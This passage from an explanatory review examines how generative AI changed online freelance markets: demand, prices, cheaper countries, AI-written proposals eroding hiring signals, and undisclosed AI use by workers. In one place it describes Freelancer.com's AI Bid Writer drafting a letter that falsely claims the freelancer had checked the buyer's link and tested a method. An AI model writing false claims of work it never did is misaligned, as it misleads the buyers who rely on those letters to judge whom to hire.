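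Most of the information about each freelancer is text, which a statistical model cannot use directly. The researchers therefore used a small language model to convert each passage into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings, such as "iOS developer" and "builds iPhone apps", get similar lists. This meant the researchers did not have to decide in advance which degrees or skills matter. As a check, they matched each freelancer with the one whose self-presentation was most similar. The two worked in the same broad field 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent for random pairs.

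They then used the four blocks to predict how many contracts each freelancer would get in each quarter. To keep the test fair, they fitted the model to other freelancers. The predictions account for about a third of the variation.

Siddiq and Zhang's last step was to work out how much each block contributes to a prediction. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. Suppose the average freelancer has a demand score of 1.0. For one freelancer, a model that uses only reputation predicts 1.4, one that uses only price predicts 1.1, and one that uses both predicts 1.6. Reputation adds 0.4 if it enters first and 0.5 if it enters after price, so its contribution is the average, 0.45. Price adds 0.1 if it enters first and 0.2 if it enters after reputation, so its contribution is 0.15. Together they make up the 0.6 by which this freelancer exceeds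 the average. Four blocks can be combined in 16 ways, and Siddiq and Zhang fitted a model for each.

The study used difference-in-differences to test whether the contributions changed more after ChatGPT's release in fields with greater AI exposure. It measured exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks for which a language model alone could cut the time needed by at least half without loss of quality. Translation has the highest score at 0.8, followed by article writing at 0.62, accounting at 0.2 and audio production at zero.

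After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed field fell by about 7 percent relative to a field with no exposure. The combined contribution of the three human capital blocks fell by 7.8 percent, split almost evenly among them, and the contribution of price rose by 1.1 percent. The changes were larger in the final year of the data, April 2025 to March 2026, when contracts were down 9.6 percent, the contribution of human capital was down 10.1 percent, and the contribution of price was up 1.8 percent.

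Much of the 7.8 percent follows from the fall in demand itself, so it does not measure how much less buyers now care about skill. As Siddiq and Zhang point out, the four contributions add up to predicted demand by construction, so when translators get less work, at least one contribution has to fall. The model can also identify translators from their profile text, such as the title "Spanish translator", a degree in translation or a list of past translation contracts. After 2022, being a translator predicts fewer contracts, even if buyers compare one translator with another exactly as before. An hourly rate reveals much less about occupation, and the contribution of price rose despite the general decline. That rise is therefore more informative than the 7.8 percent, though it is small.

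If price matters more to buyers, they could be looking for bargains or taking a high rate as a sign of quality. To find out which, Siddiq and Zhang split the freelancers into a cheaper and a more expensive half. Before ChatGPT, the expensive half got more contracts. Its lead then shrank by 3.2 percent more in the most exposed field than in an unexposed one, a difference that could be due to chance. In the final year the difference was 7.9 percent, which is statistically significant and suggests that buyers were looking for bargains.

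They also split freelancers by the strength of their profiles before ChatGPT. The lead of the stronger half shrank by 6.2 percent more in the most exposed field, and by 10.3 percent more in the final year. Part of this is probably an artefact of measuring demand as the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts. If a strong freelancer who gets four contracts a quarter and a weak one who gets two a year both lose 10 percent of their work, the measured gap narrows by about 5 percent, although buyers' preferences have not changed. This problem is smaller for the result on price because the two price groups had more similar workloads to begin with.

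The final-year shift to cheaper freelancers is still uncertain. Exposure differs only between 102 subfields, so a few unusual ones could produce a pattern. To test this, the researchers shuffled the exposure scores among subfields 2,000 times, and 12 percent of the shuffles produced a shift at least as large as the real one. Only 0.5 percent matched both the price result and the profile result, which is stronger evidence that something has changed.

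Siddiq and Zhang collected each profile only once, in March 2026, though they could tell when each review was written. A freelancer who charged $40 in 2022 and has since cut the rate to $25 therefore counts as a $25 freelancer for the whole period. This may not matter much, because the rates posted in 2026 correlate closely (0.85) with what the same people earned per hour before ChatGPT.

A bigger problem is that the data, like Hui and colleagues', leave out closed accounts, and it is unclear whether the freelancers who left charged low or high rates. The data also leave out people who joined after 2022, so the study cannot show whether low-priced newcomers took work from established freelancers.

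The exposure scores also measure only what a language model can do with text. Graphic design scores zero and most software development only 0.05, so the comparison group includes people whose work AI has affected. This probably makes the estimates too low.

They report no results by country. Price is a partial proxy for country, because Brinatti and colleagues found that a worker's country accounted for more of the variation in pay than any other factor they observed. But inexperienced freelancers and those in certain occupations also tend to charge less, so a shift to cheaper freelancers is not necessarily a shift to lower-wage countries.

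### Translators and web developers

Qiao and colleagues compared freelancers by location. They followed translators and web developers on one large platform from May 2022 to October 2023, leaving out the two months around ChatGPT's release. As a comparison, they matched each group with construction designers who had similar experience, prices and ratings but whose work ChatGPT could do little of.

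Translators took 9 percent fewer jobs after the release and, by the researchers' measure, earned 29.7 percent less. Web developers took 6.4 percent more jobs and earned 66.5 percent more by the same measure. The researchers averaged logarithms of monthly earnings, so these percentages are not changes in ordinary income. A rise from nothing to $600 counts for far more than a rise from $600 to $1,200, and freelancers in these groups took no job in their field in about four months out of five. Suppose the share of months with at least one job rose by 6 percentage points, as the researchers' other results roughly imply, and a month's work paid $600. That alone would raise the average logarithm by about 0.4, most of the 0.51 that the researchers report as a 66.5 percent rise. Web developers found work more often, but their incomes almost certainly did not grow by two-thirds.

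The comparison group, construction designers, is also a concern. When Qiao and colleagues repeated the analysis for eleven other fields, business writing and language tutoring lost jobs and the other nine gained. The largest gain, about 24 percent, was in photography. ChatGPT can hardly have created that much work for photographers, so construction designers may have been losing jobs in 2023 for reasons unrelated to AI. In that case, translators lost more than 9 percent, and web developers could have gained less than 6.4 percent or nothing. The two groups followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release, but construction could still have slumped afterwards. A smaller gain for web developers would also fit better with Demirci and colleagues' finding that software posts fell by a fifth.

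To explain why the same tool helped some freelancers and harmed others, the researchers built a model in which AI can do a share a of the tasks in a job. This lowers a freelancer's cost from c to (1 − a)c. It also lowers S(a), the amount that buyers are willing to pay, because some buyers start doing the work themselves. Freelancers gain from a small improvement in AI as long as

S′(a) + c > 0

or, in words, as long as it cuts their costs by more than it cuts what buyers will pay. Suppose a job takes $100 of a freelancer's time, and better AI takes over another tenth of it, saving $10. If buyers' willingness to pay falls by $4, freelancers do more jobs and make more profit. If it falls by $15, they do fewer and make less. Qiao and colleagues call the crossover the inflection point, and argue that AI had passed it in translation by late 2022 but not in web development.

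In this model, the price of a job falls both before and after the inflection point, because competing freelancers pass part of their savings on to buyers. So a freelancer can benefit from AI while charging less.

The researchers also studied the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. According to the model, no field that lost work after ChatGPT should gain from a better version, and none did. But only three fields had lost work, so this was a weak test. Web developers gained almost nothing further from GPT-4. The data end seven months after its release, so they cannot show whether web development has since passed its inflection point.

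American translators lost about as much work as translators elsewhere, although the estimate is imprecise enough that they could have lost almost nothing or twice as much. Among web developers, Americans took about 16 percent more jobs after ChatGPT's release, and everyone else took about 6 percent more. The researchers think this is because Americans had better access to ChatGPT and knew it better. Whatever the cause, the larger gain in a rich country is the opposite of what should happen if AI had made web developers interchangeable across borders.

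Experienced translators lost more work than others after ChatGPT's release. Those who had previously done more jobs than the median took about 14 percent fewer, compared with 4 percent fewer for the rest. ChatGPT may translate so well that experience no longer brings translators a larger share of the work, or experienced translators may have anticipated the change and moved on. Hui and colleagues found weaker evidence of a similar pattern for the most successful freelancers. Experience made no detectable difference among web developers.

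### Non-native speakers of English

The most useful thing about ChatGPT for a freelancer in Vietnam or Brazil may be that it writes fluent English. Cao and Li tested this in a working paper, *AI for Fairness?*, which Wong (2025) describes in *Levelling the playing field*. They compared non-native English speakers on Upwork with native speakers for 11 months before and after ChatGPT's release. They assumed that ChatGPT's English didn't help people who already wrote fluently.

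Work declined overall, but less for non-native speakers than for native speakers. Their relative gain was 1.5 percent in number of jobs, 4 percent in earnings per job and 5.5 percent in total earnings. Non-native speakers also moved towards larger budgets and longer projects, and those with fluent English gained more clients in high-income countries. The benefits were clearest in technical fields such as engineering, while feedback on administrative support and customer service was mixed.

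Cao and Li then ran a placebo test, moving the whole analysis back a year as if ChatGPT had appeared in November 2021. They found that non-native speakers were already gaining ground, which suggests that ChatGPT was not the only reason they were catching up.

| Gain of non-native over native speakers | After ChatGPT's release | After the pretend release a year earlier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
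| Number of jobs | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 points |
| Earnings per job | 4.0% | 2.2% | 1.8 points |
| Total earnings | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.3 points |

If non-native speakers would have kept catching up at the earlier pace without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT accounts for only about 2.3 points of their 5.5 percent gain in total earnings, and almost none of their gain in jobs. This subtraction is rough because the earlier trend might have slowed or sped up anyway, and both estimates have margins of error, so the true effect could be zero. Cao and Li warn that their main results may overstate the effect of AI.

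Some of the remaining 2.3 points may come from differences in occupation rather than better English. Native speakers are probably more common among English copywriters and editors, who lost a lot of work. Unless the comparison is between people in the same occupation, non-native speakers could look better off just because they do other work. Competition between the groups also exaggerates the gap, because when a non-native speaker wins a contract that a native speaker would have had, both the gain and the loss count towards it. Non-native speakers may also be well-paid workers in rich countries such as Germany, so the results are only indirect evidence about poorer countries.

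*Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia*, a chapter by Natarajan, Barua and colleagues in a United Nations Development Programme series, reports that some freelancers used AI translators to reach international clients. One worker in Indonesia said that local clients might pay $200 to $300 for a task, while international ones would pay $600 to $900 for a similar one. If that gap is typical, a freelancer who moves from local to foreign clients could triple the fee, and even a small improvement in access would be valuable. But the researchers interviewed only a handful of freelancers, and a worker who already had foreign clients would gain much less.

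### Falling prices in Bangladesh

For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025. Most were students, and all had earned more than $300 from at least three projects. Twenty-one used generative AI in their own work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups.

Hasan calls their situation an "adoption bind". Each freelancer adopts AI to keep up with those who use it, but competitors and buyers have the same tools, and the price of the work falls. One man, who had left graphic design for academic writing, said that "the easier the work became, the more the pricing came down". He said the freelancers he knew had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people now charge $1 to $3.

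AI can raise a designer's hourly earnings while reducing their total income. Suppose a logo once took three hours and sold for $5, or $1.67 an hour. With AI, the designer makes one in 15 minutes and sells it for $2, or $8 an hour. But the designer now needs two and a half times as many orders to earn the same total, and some buyers have started making their own logos. If no one else had AI, the designer could still charge $5 and earn $20 an hour.

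Buyers can also use AI to bargain without using it for the work. A freelancer in search engine optimization and social media marketing said that when she asked clients why they were offering less, they replied, "I can do this with AI, too." According to a web developer, clients often build 60 to 70 percent of a software project with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer to finish it. Experience kept its value in that kind of work, unlike in translation, according to Qiao and colleagues' data.

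Of the 16 who said AI was replacing freelance work, 11 thought it mainly threatened others, such as beginners, people who did not update their skills, or freelancers in other fields. They may be partly right. One web developer said AI had hurt design and content writing but web work was still in demand, which fits what Qiao and colleagues measured two years earlier.

Hasan's interviews show how prices can fall but not how often they do. Only three people described pressure on prices directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered what they charged. Hasan found participants through personal contacts and Facebook groups, and heard only the freelancers' side of their negotiations. The man who described the logo prices blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva, so a crowded market could have pushed logos below $5 even without ChatGPT.

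The freelancers whom Natarajan and colleagues interviewed in India and Indonesia also reported less demand for simple tasks. But when the researchers compared posts for work that AI does well with posts for other work, they found a weak effect that was not statistically significant.

### Share and income in cheaper countries

Freelancers in a cheaper country can win a larger share of the work and still earn less, if prices fall or there is less work to share. Commoditization makes this more likely. In the formula by Brinatti and colleagues, about 20 percent of a difference in local wages passes into pay on the platform. If AI made buyers twice as ready to switch between countries, that share would fall to 11 percent, and pay in a country with a tenth of American wages would rise from 63 to 77 percent of the American level. But the formula gives only this ratio, so the gap could also close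 because American freelancers had to cut their rates while everyone else's stayed the same.

No study has measured how the share of work done in each country changed after ChatGPT. Lower-wage countries already supplied much of the labour in 2019, when 28 percent of the freelancers on Freelancer.com were in India (Galdin and Silbert 2025, *Making Talk Cheap*). The best later evidence is Upwork's revenue from freelancers, which Stock Analysis' *Upwork Inc. (UPWK)* breaks down by country.

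| Freelancers' location | Revenue in 2024 | Revenue in the year to September 2025 | Change | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $111.7 million | $111.6 million | −0.1% | 25.4% → 25.5% |
| Philippines | $58.5 million | $58.1 million | −0.6% | 13.3% → 13.3% |
| India | $56.9 million | $54.2 million | −4.7% | 13.0% → 12.4% |
| All other countries | $212.1 million | $214.0 million | +0.9% | 48.3% → 48.9% |

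The American share held steady and India's fell, so there is no sign of a general move to cheaper countries. India's loss may have more to do with occupation than with price. Natarajan and colleagues report that Indian freelancers are concentrated in software and technology. IT and networking lost more than a quarter of its Upwork posts in 2025, according to counts that Huxiu cited.

The figures have several weaknesses. Upwork charges freelancers to apply for jobs and takes a fee from their earnings, so its revenue can change when their earnings do not. The two periods share three months, which makes the changes look smaller. The last row combines rich and poor countries, so it would not show a shift from Britain to Bangladesh. Buyers spent $4.0 billion through the site in 2025, according to Upwork's *Annual Shareholder Report 2025*. If revenue were the same proportion of pay everywhere,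 about $500 million of that would have gone to freelancers in India.

The evidence so far suggests that cheaper countries as a group have gained neither share nor income. Non-native speakers lost in 2023, though probably somewhat less than native speakers. Total spending is also shrinking in 2026. When buyers' spending falls by 3.6 percent, as it did on Upwork in the second quarter, a country with 12.4 percent of the work would need almost 12.9 percent to keep its income the same.

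A gain in share may still appear, because the shift towards cheaper freelancers that Siddiq and Zhang measured became statistically significant only in the year from April 2025, and the revenue figures cover just the first six months of that year.

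## What AI-written proposals did to hiring

Buyers who cannot tell a good freelancer from a poor one have more reason to choose by price. Ratings show how earlier jobs went, but not whether a freelancer has understood the new one. A proposal tailored to the job used to help show this. Language models now write such proposals in seconds, and buyers on Freelancer.com began to give them less weight within months of ChatGPT's release. The extent of the harm is less clear. In one simulation the most able freelancers lose a fifth of their work, but hiring and pay on Freelancer.com did not visibly change in the first months after the site began offering AI-written proposals.

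### Why tailoring revealed ability

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how something with no value of its own can reveal ability. His main example was education. Suppose employers pay graduates more, and able people find it easier to get a degree. Able people then study and others don't, so a degree identifies the able people even if the course taught them nothing. This works only if the signal takes effort or money to get, and takes less for people with the quality employers want.

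A tailored proposal can help buyers identify skilled freelancers. Suppose it raises a freelancer's chance of winning a job from 2 to 5 percent, and the job would bring a profit of $100. Tailoring is then worth $3 on average. A skilled developer understands the buyer's problem at once and writes the proposal in 6 minutes, which costs $2 at $20 an hour. A weaker developer would need 15 minutes to work out what the buyer wants, which would cost $5, so they send a standard letter instead. Buyers are therefore right to favour tailored proposals. If a language model can write one for a few cents, both developers send one, buyers can no longer use it to judge skill, and the 3-point advantage disappears.

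### Coding jobs on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert tested this idea in *Making Talk Cheap* with Freelancer.com's internal records. They studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, which were posted between January 2021 and July 2024 at fixed prices of $30 to $250. Buyers had little time to compare applicants. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that buyers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

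Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a freelancer first opening a post and the application arriving, both of which the site records. They had a plausible figure for 70 percent of applications. Before ChatGPT, freelancers took an average of 90 seconds to read the post and send a proposal, and half took less than 42 seconds.

To measure tailoring, the economists had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, compare each proposal with its job post on nine criteria and give 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five criteria concern tailoring, such as whether the freelancer had read the details, understood the goal and suggested a plan. The other four concern general quality, such as relevant experience and clear English. The score is

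s = (18/28) × (2 × tailoring points + general points)

and runs from 0 to 18. A stock letter in decent English might earn 6 general points and none for tailoring, which gives 3.86. That was also the median score before ChatGPT. If a proposal was almost identical to another from the same freelancer, it got no tailoring points. In a small check, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

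Before ChatGPT, buyers valued tailoring. Among the applications that buyers probably looked at, a score one standard deviation higher (about 3 points) raised a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as a $26 cut in the bid, when the average bid was $148. A one-standard-deviation increase in the tailoring points alone was worth $27, compared with less than $7 for the general points.

Buyers had good reason to pay for higher-scoring proposals. A given freelancer scored higher on proposals they spent longer on, and hired freelancers who had spent longer on their proposals finished the job with a five-star rating more often. This fits Spence's account, in which the proposal matters because it reveals effort that buyers cannot see.

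Average proposal scores rose from 5.2 to 7.5 for jobs posted after March 2024. Proposals written with Freelancer.com's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, averaged 11.9. Before ChatGPT, the highest-scoring proposals won jobs almost four times as often as the average one. After March 2024, the win rate was about the same at every score. But after Galdin and Silbert adjusted for bids, reputation and other differences, a score one standard deviation higher was still worth $15, or 58 percent of its old value.

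A high score also no longer predicted a five-star rating. The later sample includes only 1,659 hired freelancers, but that is enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one. Effort still predicted good ratings, but a proposal was now a poor guide to effort. Among freelancers who used the site's AI tool, those who took longer had lower scores. Scores were more spread out than before, so buyers could still see differences between proposals, but they could no longer learn much from them.

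### A simulated market without signals

These comparisons cannot show how many able freelancers lost work because of AI-written proposals, since AI was also changing the jobs themselves. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market before ChatGPT and removed the proposals from it. In the model, each freelancer chooses a bid b and an amount of effort e to make the following as large as possible:

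P(b, e) × (b − c) − e² / (2 × exp(a))

P is the chance of winning the job, and c is the freelancer's cost, meaning the lowest payment they would accept for the work. The last term is the cost of writing the proposal, which is lower for freelancers with higher ability (a).

The economists cannot observe a freelancer's cost c or ability a, but they can infer both from what freelancers do. Suppose someone bids $150 with a 2 percent chance of winning, and each extra dollar would lower that chance by 0.02 percentage points. Asking for one more dollar gains 2 cents on average and loses 0.02 percent of the profit on the job. These balance only if the profit is $100, so the freelancer's cost must be $50. Similarly, if two freelancers would gain equally from another minute of writing and one writes for longer, that person must find writing easier.

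Ability in this model therefore means whatever makes tailoring easy, so a brilliant programmer who hates writing letters would count as less able. The measure is still useful because it predicted five-star ratings. Buyers were willing to pay about $52 more for a worker who scored one standard deviation higher on it. They had almost no other way to judge this ability, because country, reputation and time of application explained only about 3 percent of the differences in it.

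In the simulation, buyers see only bids and these visible characteristics, and freelancers adjust their bids accordingly.

| Freelancers | Simulated change in how often buyers hire them |
|---|---|
| Top fifth by ability | −19% |
| Bottom fifth by ability | +14% |
| Top fifth by both ability and cost | −24% |
| Bottom fifth by ability, top fifth by cost | +39% |
| No earlier jobs on the site | −6.7% |
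| Highest reputation | +2.2% |
| From English-speaking countries | +4.5% |
| From South Asia | −2.5% |

The average winning bid falls by 5 percent, from $108 to $103, and buyers fill 1.5 percent fewer jobs. Freelancers' surplus, which is what they earn above their costs, falls by 4 percent even though they no longer spend time on proposals. Buyers' surplus rises by less than 1 percent, because lower prices make up for weaker work.

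These results depend on more able freelancers also being more expensive. Suppose Ana's work is worth $100 to a buyer and she would do the job for $60, while Ben's is worth $70 and he would do it for $40. If the buyer can tell them apart, Ben's lowest bid leaves the buyer $30 ahead, and Ana can beat that with any bid under $70. If the buyer can't tell them apart, Ben wins by bidding just under $60, and the buyer pays about $10 less for work worth $30 less. If their costs were swapped, Ana would be both better and cheaper, so she would win whether or not the proposals helped the buyer tell them apart.

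Galdin and Silbert estimate a weak positive correlation of 0.19 between ability and cost. Better developers may have higher costs because they can earn more elsewhere. Price competition therefore slightly favours weaker freelancers. In the simulation, able freelancers with low costs also lose 15 percent of their work because buyers no longer know that they are able.

In the simulation, freelancers from low-wage countries do not benefit. The changes by country are small, but they go against the idea that commoditization helps these workers. Before ChatGPT, buyers favoured applicants from English-speaking countries over otherwise similar ones from South Asia, a preference worth about $50. The model cannot separate prejudice from real differences that buyers noticed. A good proposal could offset some of this disadvantage, and without proposals buyers have less to go on besides country and reputation.

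These losses all come from a simulation, which assumes that proposals carry no information, although buyers in 2024 still gave them some weight. It leaves out interviews and paid trials, which could partly replace that information. It also ignores the future value of a good review, which is probably why the model implies that over a quarter of freelancers would have paid to get a job. In the real data, winning bids were 4.6 percent lower after ChatGPT's release than before, close to the simulated fall. But bids overall fell almost as much, and applications per job rose from 29 to 63, so the match may be a coincidence.

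### What happened after Freelancer.com offered AI proposals

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the same site after it launched its AI Bid Writer, which produces a tailored letter in one click from the job post and the freelancer's profile. At launch, only members on the Plus plan ($8.95 a month) or a more expensive plan could use it. Buyers could not see who had it or which letters it had written.

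The data cover 5.8 million bids from January to September 2023 on jobs in internet marketing and in PHP, a programming language for websites. About 65 percent of the freelancers with access tried the tool, and it produced 17 percent of all letters after the launch. Freelancers sent more than three-quarters of these letters within a minute of clicking the button.

Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. They used difference-in-differences to compare freelancers with and without access to the tool. Access raised tailoring by 19 percent, with smaller gains for freelancers who had already tailored their letters well. It also seemed to raise the chance of a callback by about 5 percent, but this estimate did not hold in their robustness checks.

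Buyers soon gave less weight to tailored letters. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52 percent, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Buyers who had hired on the site before changed more than newcomers did. The link with callbacks weakened by 70 percent for letters from the tool and by 36 percent for all other letters. Some of those other letters probably came from ChatGPT, but freelancers who wrote their own must also have lost part of the reward for doing so.

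Buyers relied more on reputation instead. The link between reputation and callbacks grew 22 percent stronger, which makes it even harder for newcomers to get a first job. This shift may not have lasted or spread to other sites, since Siddiq and Zhang found no such increase on Upwork.

Cui and colleagues found no visible change in bids, pay, or the share of jobs that led to interviews, hires or completed work. This does not refute the simulation's main result, because they counted hires but did not observe freelancers' ability. If weaker freelancers took jobs from stronger ones, the totals could stay the same. A 1.5 percent fall in hiring would also be hard to see in their charts, although a 5 percent fall in pay should have been easier to notice.

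Cui and colleagues' data also begin in January 2023, when ChatGPT was already available, and end only five months after the AI Bid Writer's launch. Galdin and Silbert estimate that buyers gave less weight to tailoring soon after ChatGPT's release, so some of the damage probably came before the data begin. Siddiq and Zhang found a shift to cheaper freelancers on Upwork from April 2025, as the simulation would predict, but AI doing more of the work itself could also explain it.

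Freelancers who edited their AI drafts were more likely to get offers. When they took about three minutes longer between clicking the button and sending the letter, the chance of an offer was about 0.73 percent, compared with 0.44 percent. The researchers compared letters by the same freelancer, so the gap is not just due to some people being more careful than others. But freelancers may spend longer on applications for jobs that suit them, which they would be more likely to win anyway.

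### When writing help hides ability and when it reveals it

An earlier experiment found that writing help raised hiring. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) studied nearly half a million jobseekers in an online labour market. They offered a random group software that pointed out errors in their resumes and suggested corrections, but did not write text for them. The group made fewer spelling and grammar mistakes, with the largest gains among weak writers, and employers hired more of them. Cui and colleagues report that employers were also no less satisfied with the group's work.

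The AI Bid Writer also helped weak writers most, but it removed evidence that employers could use. A letter that dealt with the details of a job used to show that the freelancer had understood it, and now a tool can write such a letter for anyone. Spelling mistakes may make a resume harder to read without revealing much about how well its author can program, so correcting them helps employers see ability that was already there. A resume's polish also shows little about the effort put into a particular application, because the same resume can serve for many. In the experiment, only some jobseekers got help, and part of their gain may have come at the expense of the others. Giving the software to everyone might raise total hiring much less.

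Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argue more generally that the effect depends on whether experts or novices gain more from AI. Suppose a buyer would give an expert's letter 7 out of 10 and a novice's letter 4. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's and 4 to the novice's, both get 8 and the buyer can't tell them apart. If it adds 3 to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, the scores are 10 and 5, and the expert stands out more. A small advantage for experts isn't enough to make them easier to spot, because AI also helps some people more than others for reasons unrelated to expertise, which makes letters less reliable.

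The researchers tested this in 2023 with paid participants from Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies. They had 343 people write job applications or business pitches in one field where they had experience and one where they had none. Each person wrote first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with relevant experience, such as hiring or investing, estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert.

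The evaluators' errors were 4 to 9 percent larger when the writers could use ChatGPT. On average, evaluators gave writers a 45 percent chance of being an expert, with or without ChatGPT, when the true figure was 50 percent. But they found it harder to tell which writers were experts when ChatGPT was available. They also said they would pay about $2 more per application for a background check or market research, though they did not have to spend any money.

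Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, however, ChatGPT helped experts more than novices. Evaluators' errors about these writers were roughly 16 percent smaller with ChatGPT by one measure, but almost unchanged by another. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts know the English terms of their field and can direct ChatGPT better. This could help buyers recognize skilled freelancers in poorer countries, but the evidence is indirect. The group included France, Poland, Mexico and South Korea, and none of the writing was for a real job.

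In an experiment by economists at Tilburg University, recruiters from large Dutch companies judged cover letters that jobseekers had written with or without ChatGPT. The tool improved the letters but not the applicants' chances, according to SUFE's university newsletter article *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026). It mostly improved the generic parts, while the recruiters cared about personal motivation and clear writing. Before ChatGPT, buyers on Freelancer.com likewise paid little for general quality.

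Buyers can also use AI to write job posts. Galdin and Silbert suggest that this could improve hiring, because buyers write posts mainly to inform applicants, while freelancers write proposals to persuade buyers. In the one test of this, *Generative AI and Labor Market Matching Efficiency* (2025), Wiles and Horton found that buyers on a similar site who had AI help with writing listed more jobs but made no more hires, as Cui and colleagues report. One likely reason is that the effort of writing a post used to put off buyers who were not serious. If so, freelancers now spend more time, and on some sites more money on application fees, applying for jobs that nobody will get.

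### Misrepresentation and the platforms' own tools

Using the AI Bid Writer is not misrepresentation in itself. Freelancer.com includes the tool in its paid plans and chose not to show buyers which letters come from it, so a freelancer who uses it is using the site as intended. Freelancers on Upwork who accept a draft from its assistant, Uma, are in much the same position. Buyers care most about undisclosed AI use in the work they pay for, and the proposal is not part of that work. The platform bears more responsibility than the freelancer for any false impression about who wrote the letter. Freelancer.com does not seem to have gained much from the tool, since sales of the plans that include it did not jump at the launch.

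Freelancers are still responsible for what their letters claim, even when the AI Bid Writer drafts them. Cui and colleagues reproduce one of the tool's letters, written for a buyer who wanted a scrolling effect on a website. It says that the freelancer has checked the buyer's link and that the proposed method works on the buyer's demo site. The tool drafts from the job post and the freelancer's profile and does not test anything, so the claim is false unless the freelancer tried the method. Most freelancers send such letters within a minute, so few can have checked claims like these.

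An AI-written letter can also mislead a buyer who treats it as a sample of the freelancer's own work. This may happen when a copywriter applies, but a web developer who uses AI to write a letter gives no false impression of their programming.

Labelling AI-written letters would solve only part of the problem. Evaluators in the Cowgill experiment knew which letters could have been written with ChatGPT and still made larger errors about them, because a label cannot restore information that is no longer in the text. Labels could help freelancers who write their own letters, since buyers would have less reason to discount those letters along with the AI-written ones. But Freelancer.com can reliably label only the drafts its own tool produces, not letters that freelancers paste in from ChatGPT.

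## Undisclosed AI use in the work delivered

Buyers pay for the finished work rather than the proposal, so they have more to lose from undisclosed AI use in the work. The best measurements of such use come from crowd-work sites, where people do small paid tasks such as surveys. They range from 8 percent of workers on one site to 84 percent on another, and neither figure can be assumed to hold for Upwork or Fiverr. Experts who check AI agents' work on real freelance projects still find that most of it fails, but many buyers cannot check that closely.

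### When AI use deceives the buyer

In July 2023, the online technology magazine Rest of World reported on Jessica Tarriela, a virtual assistant in the Philippines who writes emails and blog posts for a client in the United States. When he asked whether she would be open to using AI, she told him she already did. The magazine also described freelancers who openly advertise AI work, including one who offered 120 AI-written articles on Fiverr for $90, or 75 cents each. Buyers who have agreed to AI use are not deceived by it. Agreed use is also spreading. OpenAI and Upwork found in November 2026 that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work.

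A freelancer who accepts a contract that forbids AI and then knowingly uses it deceives the buyer, but it can be unclear what the ban covers. Rest of World paid a copywriter in Lagos for one blog post written with AI and one without, and she used Grammarly, a program that corrects writing, on both. Shweta Bose, who retouches photographs in Delhi for American estate agents, uses a Photoshop feature that fills in parts of an image from a typed instruction. A buyer who writes "no AI" in a contract may or may not object to either tool, so a freelancer can break the ban without meaning to.

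Inventing credentials, sources or an author is deceptive whatever tool the freelancer uses. Language models make it easier because they can generate a plausible expert and quotation in seconds.

People disagree most about AI use that neither the buyer nor the freelancer mentioned. One view is that a buyer who pays a fixed price is buying a result, and freelancers have never had to list their tools. Upwork's chief executive said in 2026 that buyers now assume freelancers use AI, and a buyer who assumes this is not deceived. The opposing view is that many buyers agreed to a price because they thought a person would spend days on the job, and that the freelancer often knows this.

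How much undisclosed AI use matters depends largely on whether the buyer is paying for human work. A researcher who pays for survey answers wants to know what people think, so an AI answer is worthless to them. A shop owner who orders product descriptions mostly wants accurate text that sells. Some buyers of novels and illustrations care who made them, and others do not. Onyi, a freelance writer interviewed by the African technology news site TechCabal, ghostwrites blog posts and romance novels on Upwork for $50 to $80 per 5,000 words. She said that AI tools generate about 60 percent of the words in her drafts. This is undisclosed AI use if her clients believe she writes every sentence, but she is deceiving nobody if they assume she uses such tools. The article does not establish which they believe.

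A freelancer who used AI but denies it when the buyer asks is lying, and so is one who bills twenty hours for a job that took two. It also matters how much the AI did. Schirra and colleagues interviewed 17 people who take part in online studies and found that they used language models to polish their answers rather than to create them. A buyer who sees only the finished text usually cannot tell whether AI polished it or wrote it.

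Buyers can also conceal AI use, for example by having a freelancer repair an AI draft and presenting the result as their own work. In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) asks who should be accountable in that case and suggests that platforms and clients adopt disclosure norms matching those researchers are asked to follow in their own writing.

### How common hidden use is on crowd-work sites

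In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 percent of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowd-work site, used language models when asked to summarize texts. They based the estimate on workers' keystrokes and a classifier trained to tell AI text from human text. Xu and Malkin (2026) report in *A Penny for Your Prompts* that banning copy and paste or showing the text as an image reduced AI use but did not end it.

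For their own study in July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin recruited 250 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and Prolific, the site that supplied the participants for the Cowgill experiment. All had approval ratings above 98 percent. Most received $1.25 for a five-minute survey about drones and privacy, and all knew the researchers would record their typing and clicks.

The researchers flagged anyone who copied text from the survey and then pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere. They also flagged people who pasted something into every open question, or whose pasted answers included text from a chatbot's menu, such as "Ask ChatGPT". They counted anyone who admitted at the end to using AI as well.

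By these rules, 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8 percent) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7 percent) had used AI. The groups are small, so the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 percent on Prolific and from 71 to 91 percent on Mechanical Turk, but the gap between the sites is far too wide to be due to chance.

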